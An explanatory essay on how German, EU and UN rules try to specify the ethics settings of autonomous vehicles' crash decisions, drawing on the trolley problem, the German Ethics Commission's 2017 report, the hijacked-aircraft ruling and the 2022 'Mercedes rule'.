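# How regulators specify ethical settings for autonomous vehicle crash decisions

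## What does it mean to specify a crash decision?

An autonomous vehicle performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under defined conditions. The hardware and software that do the driving form its automated driving system (ADS). An ADS will sometimes meet a crash dilemma, a situation in which every available manoeuvre risks serious harm to someone, and it will still select one. Governments have tried to address such cases since at least 2017, when an ethics commission set up by the German transport minister published rules on them. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for driverless vehicles, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An engineer who has to comply with such rules needs a specification, which is a statement precise enough for the engineer to build to and for an examiner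 to test whether the engineer did.

### One emergency

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving north beside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of the crash. The Jaguar was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, and five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Jaguar braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

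Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the vehicle to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

In rough outline, the vehicle's software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a picture of the objects around the vehicle, predicts what each road user will do next, and generates possible paths for the vehicle. Several times a second, a part of the software called the trajectory planner compares these paths and selects one. In its textbook form, the planner uses a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for whatever the designers want the vehicle to avoid, such as collision risk or delay, and selects the path with the lowest total. Waymo's *Demonstrably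 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a separate onboard layer then checks the proposed path before the vehicle follows it.

The Santa Monica case was hardly a dilemma. The queue was to the Jaguar's left and the girl was heading for the kerb on its right, so braking hard in the lane looks like the best available move for everybody. But NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby when it opened its own investigation. Suppose the girl had stepped out later, so that she would have died if the car only braked, but a swerve would have spared her at some risk to the guard. The planner would have gone through the same steps, and its scores would have determined who bore the risk.

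### How a score distributes harm

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, worked through a case of this kind. An autonomous vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for two vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course (unlikely by now) and otherwise produces a severe crash. Goodall's simple version of the scoring formula is

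$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of one path, *s(x)* is the severity of an outcome, and *P(x | X)* is its probability if the vehicle takes that path. The path's expected harm is the sum of these severities, each multiplied by its probability.

This example uses invented numbers to show where ethics enters the calculation. It scores each of the three paths twice on a severity scale where higher is worse, first counting everyone's injuries equally, then counting injuries on the bus double.

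| Path | Severity for the car's occupants | Severity for people on the bus | Probability of a crash | Score, equal weights | Score, bus counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the bridge | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| Head-on into the bus | 40 | 25 | 100% | 65 | 90 |
| Squeeze past | 70 | 30 | 90% | 90 | 117 |

The car hits the bus when the weights are equal and drives off the bridge when the bus counts double. Only the weight on the bus differs between the two columns; the physics and sensor readings are the same. That weight is part of the ethics setting, the part of the software's rules or weights that determines how risk of harm is distributed among people.

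Every design includes a setting, even if the designer never thinks about it. Adding up all the injuries sets the weight to one, and scoring only damage to the car and its occupants sets it to zero. Even a vehicle with no scoring, built to brake hard and hold its lane whatever happens, puts the risk on whoever is in front of it or close behind. Goodall's point that a human driver decides in the moment, while the logic of an automated choice dates from months or years before, applies to all of these designs.

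The same goes for ordinary driving. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran a planner through 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and highway traffic and varied whose risk the cost function included. In one scenario, a vehicle turning left at a T-junction went before the approaching car arrived when the function included only the vehicle's own risk, but stopped and let the car pass when it included everyone's. Over all the scenarios, switching from the vehicle's own risk to everyone's raised the vehicle's risk score by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The simulated road users never reacted to the vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how well those road users could predict it, so nobody should expect the same percentages on a real street. The study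 matters here because changing the formula shifted risk from some people to others.

Developers are also moving away from hand-written cost functions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve have all moved towards large neural networks that learn to drive from data. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a reason for dropping the older approach: "codifying human values was really difficult." In a learned planner, an engineer may find no line of code that compares a pedestrian's risk with a passenger's. The comparison still takes place in the network's learned weights, which are shaped by the driving examples that engineers supply and the rewards and penalties they use in training. Where the law contains no rule on the matter, the manufacturer's employees decide how heavily to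 penalise a simulated collision with a cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly on the designer.

### What the trolley problem was for

Crash dilemmas make most people think of the trolley problem, and the association has caused a fair amount of confusion. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in a paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where five men are working and a track where one man is working. The tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Either the driver or the judge can act so that one person dies instead of five. Yet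 we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us are appalled by the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

Foot's explanation was that we have negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties, to bring them aid, and that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be violating a negative duty to fulfil a positive one.

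The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this explanation failed. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed the story so that the driver has fainted and a bystander stands next to a switch. Throwing the switch would kill one person, while doing nothing would only let five die. By Foot's reasoning the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson judged that the bystander may throw it. She also judged that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the difficulty of explaining why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

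Both philosophers started from verdicts about particular cases and looked for a principle that would explain them. Citing the trolley problem as proof that a car should hit one pedestrian to spare five therefore mistakes the argument's starting point for its result. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, makes this complaint at length and extends it to older cases from German criminal law. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop and will kill someone whether he goes straight, left or right. Kohler concluded that a court certainly could not punish the motorist for steering. That is a judgement on one frightened person after the event, and it does not follow that a legislature should instruct every car in the country to steer the same way.

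Unlike Kohler's motorist, a regulator has time to think, and its rule will cover every vehicle of a given design and people whom nobody can yet name. The rule also has to deal in probabilities, because one that assumed outcomes were known in advance would be written for cases that almost never occur. The planner might have to choose between a 30 per cent chance of breaking a cyclist's leg and a 2 per cent chance of killing a passenger. Foot herself remarked that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survive, but she set that uncertainty aside because it would have blurred the distinction she was testing.

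Kirchmair grants that cars will not constantly face trolley cases, which critics often call too far-fetched to deserve regulation. But he adds that with millions of cars on the road, even the most extraordinary scenario becomes more likely to occur. In his view, the hard question is what probability of collision is acceptable given the harm that would follow, and it arises whenever every option carries some chance of collision and harm. I find no estimate in his argument of how often extraordinary scenarios will occur, but the argument does not depend on one, because a car uses the weights in its cost function on every trip.

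### The kinds of official text

Official statements about crash dilemmas come in several legal forms, and the form determines who has to obey them. The German Ethics Commission's report is an advisory guideline that binds nobody, but German legislators borrowed from it. Kirchmair traces how the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, a binding statute, includes some of the commission's rules and omits others. A government decree of 2022 added technical detail.

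A type-approval rule sets out what a vehicle design must satisfy before an authority certifies it for sale. One such global rule, draft UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, is not yet in force. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Officials have also drafted a companion text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which explains the requirements with examples "without introducing new obligations". The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

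Engineering bodies write technical standards, which are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The best known in this field is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a "recommended practice" that sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system assists a human who is still driving. From Level 3 upwards, an ADS does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still need a human to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no human fallback but works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

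The threshold for crash dilemmas is Level 3, because SAE treats crash avoidance and mitigation as part of the automated driving system's function from that level up. Goodall doubted that the human fallback at Level 3 would change much in an emergency, since a person with only a few seconds' warning can hardly take control and choose well.

The safety case is the only one of these that the manufacturer writes. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe, and a regulator may require one instead of a fixed list of test results. Sidley's lawyers describe it as the "center of gravity" of the UN's draft global technical regulation, the companion to Regulation No. 185 for countries that do not use type approval.

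### Four tests of a specification

Whatever its legal form, a text about crash decisions works as a specification only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms are defined in quantities that the vehicle can measure.
2. It yields an answer for every case in its scope.
3. It ranks its own requirements where they conflict.
4. An examiner can check compliance.

These four tests check whether a rule is precise, not whether it is just. A rule that every car must minimise injury to its own occupants, measured on a published injury scale, and brake hard to break ties could pass all four and still be terrible.

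A planner works with distances, speeds, types of object and probabilities, and most moral language is hard to express in those terms. An instruction to stay 1.5 metres from cyclists can go almost directly into software. An instruction to avoid unnecessary harm first requires someone to decide how many broken legs equal a death. Goodall calls the severity function the most morally difficult part of his formula for this reason. He also uses Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, rewritten for cars, to show what happens when a machine takes an undefined word literally. The law forbids a vehicle to injure a human or let one come to harm. Read literally, it would prohibit sudden braking, because of the whiplash, and might prevent the car from driving at all.

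A complete specification is hard to write because traffic situations vary so widely. Goodall asks whether it matters in his bridge case if the bus is empty, or has one passenger or three, and whether they are children. He considers it somewhat futile to keep adding rules as such questions come up. Drafters can easily cover every unlisted case with a default, such as braking and staying in the lane, but they then have to accept whatever it does in situations that nobody pictured.

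Requirements can also conflict, even when each is clear. "Never leave the lane" and "never hit a pedestrian" conflict when someone steps off the kerb too late for the car to stop. Drafters can rank requirements strictly, so that the higher one always wins, or weight them, so that a large enough gain on one can outweigh a loss on another. Strict ranking is less safe than it sounds, because almost every manoeuvre carries some tiny risk to life. If any reduction in that risk outranks preventing any number of serious injuries, the injuries will almost never affect the choice. Weights avoid this problem, but someone has to publish how much each harm counts relative to the others.

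The US and UN take different approaches to checking compliance. Federal law requires American vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, Sidley notes, whereas the draft UN global regulation contains no quantitative performance requirements. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach has some merit, since no test track can reproduce every street and an auditor who examines a manufacturer's reasoning can cover far more situations. But the auditor needs a standard to judge that reasoning against. If the rule doesn't specify how to divide risk between a passenger and a pedestrian, two manufacturers could divide it in opposite ways and both produce a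 respectable safety case.

Learned planners are even harder to examine, because nobody can read an ethics setting from a neural network's weights. The examiner has to infer it by running the system through many simulated emergencies and recording who ends up at risk.

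## What did the German Ethics Commission decide about unavoidable crashes?

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission tried to specify what an autonomous vehicle should do when someone will be hurt whatever it does. One rule bans offsetting victims, which means treating the death of fewer people as justified because it saves more. The same rule says that programming cars to injure fewer people may be justifiable. Programmers need to know how to reconcile these two statements.

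Alexander Dobrindt, then transport minister, appointed the commission, which first met on 30 September 2016. According to the Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), its aims included clarifying how automated vehicles should behave in accidents and possibly drawing up guidelines for programmers. Its broader formal brief was to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines" for automated and connected driving. acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) records that Dobrindt and the commission's chair presented the finished report in Berlin on 20 June 2017.

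The commission's chair was Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The transport ministry's (BMVI) official English text, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists thirteen other members. They included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of Germany's main motoring club, the chairman of the consumer federation, an auxiliary bishop and several philosophers, lawyers and engineers. None of them came from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation.

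Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on "situations involving unavoidable harm", one of the commission's five. The commission also heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemmas. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had already discussed a program that weighs potential victims against one another once a crash is unavoidable. The commission was therefore exposed early on to the idea of counting victims.

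### Five rules about harm

Five of the report's twenty rules bear directly on crash dilemmas. Rule 2 puts the protection of people ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". The German word translated as "utilitarian considerations" means considerations of usefulness in general, so the rule ranks people above things like convenience and doesn't take a side on utilitarianism as a moral theory. Rule 2 also says that authorities may license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Because this test measures total harm, a design could pass it easily and still divide the remaining harm unfairly.

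Under Rule 5, manufacturers should use every available technical means to prevent dilemmas, for instance by restricting where the vehicle operates, improving its sensors and brakes, and programming it to drive defensively. The rule defines a dilemma as a situation in which the vehicle must cause one of two evils "between which there can be no trade-off".

If a crash cannot be prevented, rule 7 gives human life top priority. As far as technically feasible, programmers must program the vehicle to allow damage to property or animals where this prevents injury to people.

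Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought that such choices depend too much on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, for anyone to standardise them clearly or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It relied on the distinction in German criminal law between unlawful and culpable acts. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission doubted that anyone could turn such after-the-fact judgments into general instructions for a machine, and it asked for an independent public agency to collect lessons from real cases. Rule 8 doesn't stop a vehicle from selecting a manoeuvre in a dilemma, which it will do in any case.

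Rule 9 contains four instructions:

- Vehicles must not distinguish between people by personal characteristics such as age, sex or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims.
- Programming of a general kind that aims at fewer injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in generating mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties.

A non-involved party is someone who took no part in creating the traffic risk. The commission never explained who meets that description. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably does, but it is much less clear whether a cyclist in traffic or a passenger asleep in a robotaxi does.

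### The cliff road and the road tanker

The commission explained its reasoning in a commentary after the rules. The commentary begins with the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could drive off the cliff and die, or continue towards the children and risk killing them. In an automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make that choice in advance.

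The BMVI report gives no answer to this case. The commission worried that even if the programmer made the "correct" ethical decision, someone else would be deciding whether the driver lives. People would then no longer govern themselves in life-or-death situations, and if the state prescribed the programming, it would be acting paternalistically. But the children don't get to decide anything, whether the programmer or a human driver makes the choice. The argument therefore explains how the person in the car would lose self-determination, but very little about the people in front of it.

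Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and a member of the commission, was more definite. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, he described a car on a narrow path between a cliff face and a drop when a child appears too close for the car to stop. He said programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the only option is to brake as effectively as possible. This rule is clear enough to program, but it still means a programmer decides in advance who bears the risk, which the commission had found troubling.

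The commission then raised a difficulty with its own rule 7. Hitting property might also hurt people, for example by causing a road tanker to spill oil or bringing down a city's power grid. The commission conceded that nobody can consistently minimise injuries without forecasting such consequences. It kept the rule anyway, because a plausible rule that engineers can implement now, and that helps in most cases, is better than one they cannot yet implement. This seems sound as practical reasoning, but the commission wrote no exception for cases like the tanker, which leaves an acknowledged gap in the rule.

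The English translation of the commentary sounds stricter than the German original. It says that preference is "always" given to damaging property over injuring people, but the German text uses *grundsätzlich*, which in legal German usually means "in principle" and leaves room for exceptions.

### The hijacked aircraft

For choices between lives, the commission relied on an aviation case. The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a January 2003 incident in which an armed man in a hijacked aircraft threatened Frankfurt's banking district. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if nothing else would avert the danger. Six frequent flyers challenged the provision, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

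Part of the ruling concerned the limits on using the military inside Germany. The rest concerned the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The judges held that by shooting down the plane the state would treat its innocent passengers and crew as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others". They saw no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that carried nobody, or only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time by giving up their plan.

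The judges also went through several arguments for the provision, and their replies matter for cars:

- **Consent.** Some people argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the possibility of being shot down in such an emergency. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **The passengers are doomed anyway.** They answered that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long that person has left to live. They added that people on the ground could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed.
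- **The duty to protect people on the ground.** The state has such a duty, but it may fulfil it only by means that the constitution allows.

The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who ordered or carried out such a shooting anyway. Rule 8 similarly leaves room to excuse a driver afterwards. The court also left open whether citizens could ever have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community when an attack aims to destroy the state.

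The commission acknowledged that both lawyers and ethicists dispute the judgment, but it said that lawmakers should observe it.

### Counting victims in advance

The commission accepted the judgment but argued that programming a car beforehand is different, because nobody yet knows who will be hurt and the vehicle has to rely on predicted probabilities. In its view, engineers could therefore justify software that prefers property damage to injury, injury to death, and fewer victims to more, if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Before anyone could identify the victims, such software would have been in the interest even of the people it later killed.

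The BMVI report draws a comparison with compulsory vaccination. A vaccination law lowers everyone's risk of infection, although the vaccine will harm a few people who can't be identified in advance. The commission argued that being vaccinated is still in each person's interest.

The Commission refused to infer from this that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, though not one for which a careful manufacturer must always pay. It wrote that nobody's duty of solidarity to others extends to giving up their own life.

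The commission considered a possible exception for cases where several lives are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to the commission to require the action that would result in the fewest deaths. The commission admitted that it had not resolved this question satisfactorily or reached full consensus, and it recommended further study.

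Whether the exception applies depends largely on who counts as already in danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it heads towards three people, and it can turn only towards one person on the pavement. That person is safe unless the car turns, so the exception probably doesn't apply. If all four are standing in the road and the car can miss either the three or the one, the exception probably applies. The commission did not work through cases like these. A trajectory planner needs a rule for who counts as already in danger, because everyone the car could reach is at some risk.

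The hijacked plane is a worse problem for the exception, because the court forbade shooting it down even though the case appears to fit. Everybody involved is already in immediate danger, and shooting the plane down would save the most people. To keep both the judgment and the exception, the commission needed a further difference between the two situations.

The court's point about using people as a means may not distinguish the car from the plane. The lone pedestrian's death isn't needed to save the three, because the car only has to go somewhere else. But the passengers' deaths weren't needed either. Shooting down an empty plane would have protected the people on the ground just as well, and the court had no objection to that. If the passengers still count as means to an end, the lone pedestrian may too.

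### Occupants and bystanders

The commission discussed the people inside the car only briefly, and made two points that are in tension. It wrote that requiring a driver or user to sacrifice his own life for others would be incompatible with human dignity, so protecting oneself is "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent parties. But its next sentence repeats the principle from rule 9 that those involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

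The English translation uses "innocent parties" in the first statement and "those who are not involved" in the second, which could suggest that they concern different people. The German original, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren*, uses *Unbeteiligte* in both. So an occupant's safety need not give way to that of a non-involved party, but an occupant may not sacrifice a non-involved party.

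The commission's position comes close to a contradiction in the cliff road case. Driving over the edge would sacrifice the driver, which the commission ruled out, but staying on the road may kill children to spare the driver. The children seem to be non-involved parties, even though they are playing in the road.

The two statements are consistent only if "sacrifice" has a narrow meaning. Perhaps a car that brakes in its lane sacrifices nobody, even if it hits a child, while a car that swerves onto the pavement to save its passenger sacrifices the person it hits. This reading fits Lütge's answer about the narrow path, but it implies that the car only failed to prevent the child's death. Philippa Foot's analysis of the runaway tram counts against that, because her driver injures someone on either track by driving the tram. Likewise, a car that hits a child while braking has injured the child,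 whatever its designers intended.

### Can the report be made consistent?

Lütge defended reducing casualties when an interviewer at TUM asked whether it contradicts the ruling on hijacked planes. He saw "an important ethical difference" because the plane contains real, identifiable people, and nobody may decide to bring about an individual's death. A car, he argued, follows general programming to reduce casualties, written without knowing who the victims will be or classifying them beforehand. He added that severity matters as well as numbers, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

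The defence can be taken further than he took it. Engineers constantly choose between designs by estimating how many injuries each will cause. Software that slows down beside parked cars protects a child who might run out, and it does so without choosing a victim. Regulators who license automated vehicles because they cause less harm than human drivers know that those vehicles will still kill some people, and rule 2 calls for this comparison. If the ban on offsetting covered all such reasoning, nobody could license a car. So the ban must cover only choosing a particular person to be harmed in order to save others. On this reading, the two sentences of rule 9 don't conflict, because the rule permits reducing injuries through design and bans only the choice of a victim.

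Like a car's programming, the Aviation Security Act was a general rule. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be aboard the plane. The people who challenged it were frequent flyers who might one day be on such a flight, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the authorisation itself, although no order to shoot had been given. If anonymity at the time of drafting were enough to make a rule acceptable, the Act should have survived. Also, by the time a car carries out its programming, its sensors have located a particular cyclist, much as a fighter pilot has located a particular plane.

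The commission's claim that the software was in the interest of those it later kills is also fairly close to the consent argument that the judges dismissed. They differ because something can be in a person's interest without that person having agreed to it. But the judges focused on what the state does to the people aboard, which leaves little room for arguing from what would have been in their interest earlier. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) raises a related constitutional worry that a law permitting algorithms to make life-and-death decisions could be understood as endorsing the unequal value of human lives.

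The condition of equal risk reduction is even harder to meet. In an invented example, cars face 1,000 dilemmas. In each, the car must hit either a person walking alone or a group of three, and it kills everyone it hits. If the cars choose at random, about 500 lone walkers and 1,500 members of groups die. If they always spare the group, all 1,000 lone walkers die and nobody else does.

| Risk of death in one of these dilemmas | Random choice | Always spare the group |
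|---|---|---|
| Someone equally likely to be in any of the 4,000 positions | 50% | 25% |
| Someone who always walks in a group of three | 50% | 0% |
| Someone who always walks alone | 50% | 100% |

Total deaths fall by half, and a person with average habits is much safer, but a nurse who walks home alone after every night shift is in twice as much danger. She might still be safer than she is among human drivers if automated cars cause far fewer crashes overall, and perhaps the commission had that comparison in mind. But her risk has not fallen "in equal measure" with everyone else's. Vaccination differs because doctors can exempt people they know to be at special risk, whereas a car that spares the larger group cannot exempt people who walk alone, since it spares the group by hitting them instead.

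The most promising way to distinguish the car from the plane is by the probability of death. The judges stressed that shooting down an aircraft would kill everyone on board in virtually all cases. Most car manoeuvres carry much smaller risks. States impose small risks on people whenever they permit road traffic, and Kirchmair points out that the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't oblige them to ban it merely because it is dangerous. He considers hijacked planes fundamentally different from car crashes and of little help in regulating them. He thinks minimising harm should have a prominent role because the state has a duty to protect life, possibly even when that means offsetting some lives against others.

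The defence therefore works for designs that make everyone safer, and probably for manoeuvres that shift a small risk from one person to another, but not for a rule that steers a car at a lone pedestrian who will almost certainly die. The commission did not suggest how probable a death must be before an acceptable risk becomes a forbidden sacrifice, perhaps because, as it had noted, cars could not yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash. But a cost function applies the same weights to a remote risk and to a near-certain death unless someone programs in a threshold.

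Kirchmair also accuses the commission of confusing a German criminal-law case with the trolley problem. In 1951 the jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Like Kohler with his motorist, Welzel asked only whether the official was culpable. Some of the confusion comes from the English translation, which has "trolley problem" where the German uses the customary name for Welzel's case. But the charge has substance, because the German commentary later uses the two labels interchangeably. The slip is odd, since rule 8 carefully separates excusing a person afterwards from instructing a machine beforehand.

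Later accounts of the commission's position also differ in emphasis. Porsche, in an article that quotes Lütge on the ban on discrimination by age or gender, states that programming to minimise the number of injuries is permitted, while the commission wrote only that it may be justifiable. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) write in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the commission judged it illegitimate to offset lives against one another. They think the later statute plausibly takes a similar "Kantian" view of victim numbers, after Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Lütge could hold both positions by distinguishing, as he does, between general programming and identified victims. Even so, he and his co-authors wrote that developers and users need a clear statement, and that the public sector should provide it because companies lack the moral legitimacy.

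The federal government had already adopted a cautious interpretation. In the action plan it sent to parliament that August, it wrote that programming to reduce injuries could be justifiable only if it complied with the bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing non-involved parties (Bundesregierung, 2017). This gives the bans priority over the permission to reduce injuries, whereas the text of rule 9 does not. The government also promised a binding legal framework for unavoidable crashes, with three principles: avoid such situations as far as possible, always put preventing injury to people before preventing damage to property, and never classify people by personal characteristics. None of these principles addressed the number of victims, and the government promised to continue studying dilemmas.

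## What do German and EU law now require of the vehicle?

The German parliament wrote the government's three principles for unavoidable crashes into the Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect in July 2021. In 2022 the transport ministry issued a decree with the technical details, and the European Commission issued a regulation for the whole EU. Both added that people outside the vehicle must not rank below the people inside it. None of these texts contains the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting victims.

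The rules cover only vehicles that need no driver. Under the German Act, such a vehicle may drive itself within an area that the responsible authority has approved, while a person called the technical supervisor is available to switch it off or authorise a manoeuvre. The supervisor need not watch constantly and may oversee several vehicles, so the software must respond without human help in an emergency that lasts a second or two.

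### The three clauses of the Act

Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act lists the equipment a driverless vehicle must have. Item 2 requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules and to have an accident-avoidance system. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that parliament passed almost unchanged, describes that system in three clauses.

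Clause (a) requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. It does not define a unit of harm or a method for adding harms together, so an engineer can read it only as a statement of purpose.

Clause (b) applies when the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another. The system must then take account of how important each interest is, and human life has the highest priority. In German law these interests include life, physical integrity and property, so a car that must hit either a pedestrian or a parked van has to hit the van. The clause does not resolve cases where the same interest is at stake on both sides. It also ranks only life explicitly. A court would surely rank physical injury above property damage, but it would have to infer that from the word "importance". The Ethics Commission had gone further and asked programmers to accept damage to property or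 animals wherever this prevents injury to people.

When the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, clause (c) prohibits the system from applying any "further weighting" based on personal characteristics. Kirchmair's English translation uses "harm to human life", but the German word, *Gefährdung*, means endangerment. Endangerment suits a trajectory planner better, because a planner can estimate the risk of death on each path but cannot determine who will die.

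Clause (c) is narrower than the Ethics Commission's rule, which banned distinctions based on personal characteristics in every unavoidable accident. Read literally, the clause would not stop a car from using age to decide whom to injure, provided nobody's life was in danger. It also doesn't stop a car from considering how many people would be harmed, since the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members.

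### The Mercedes rule

In October 2016, a few weeks after the Ethics Commission first met, Mercedes safety manager Christoph von Hugo told the American magazine *Car and Driver* that if a car can definitely save one person, it should save that person, by which he meant the one inside. He reasoned that if a car sacrifices its passenger to spare other people, there is no way to know what will happen to those people next.

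News reports turned this into a plan to put Mercedes owners before pedestrians, and Kirchmair cites that version as something the law must stop. Daimler, the parent company, replied that the magazine had misrepresented von Hugo, that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. The German news site Zeit Online ran a headline meaning that a Mercedes driver's life is worth no more than anyone else's.

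Kirchmair writes that the German authorities introduced the so-called Mercedes rule in response to the remark. He cites press coverage and the decree's text but no drafting document, and the rule came nearly six years after the remark. The nickname is therefore better evidence of how lawyers understand the rule than of why officials wrote it.

The Mercedes rule is in Annex 1 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The annex first sets a general duty to avoid a collision whenever the vehicle can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody. The Mercedes rule applies when the vehicle could protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside. In that case, the protection of the people outside must not rank below that of the occupants.

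This sets only a minimum. In Goodall's bridge example, the Mercedes rule would forbid the car's software from giving injuries on the oncoming bus a weight below one. It would allow equal weights, in which case the car hits the bus, or double weight for the bus, in which case the car drives off the bridge. Another sentence in the annex gives the highest priority to everyone's safety, including the occupants'. That may suggest equal weights, but an engineer could hardly derive a number from it.

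Some of von Hugo's reasoning could also still apply under the rule. Suppose the software estimates that braking in the lane gives the passenger a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian a 50 per cent chance because nobody can predict which way he will jump. A planner that weights both lives equally will swerve towards the pedestrian. The manufacturer has not subordinated him to the passenger, but the car endangers him because his movements are uncertain.

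The Mercedes rule does not cover the first Mercedes system to win approval. Kirchmair notes that the German authorities approved this Level 3 system in December 2021. Section 1e does not apply to it because a Level 3 system may still need a human to take over.

### What the lawmakers left out

The table compares the Ethics Commission's main positions on unavoidable harm with the binding texts.

| Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act and decree | EU regulation |
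|---|---|---|
| Put people before property and animals | Human life has the highest priority; other interests count by importance | Human life has the highest priority |
| Ignore personal characteristics | Required where lives are in danger | Required where lives are in danger |
| Do not offset victims | No rule | No rule |
| General programming for fewer injuries may be justifiable | Duty to reduce harm, with no mention of numbers | Duty to minimise risks, with no mention of numbers |
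| Do not sacrifice non-involved parties | Nobody outside may rank below the occupants | Nobody outside may rank below the occupants |
| Occupants need not sacrifice themselves | No specific rule | No specific rule |

In its 2017 action plan, the government accepted programming for fewer injuries only within a ban on offsetting victims against one another. The Act imposes a duty to reduce harm but omits that ban. A manufacturer that reads clause (a) on its own could reasonably conclude that hitting one person instead of three reduces harm.

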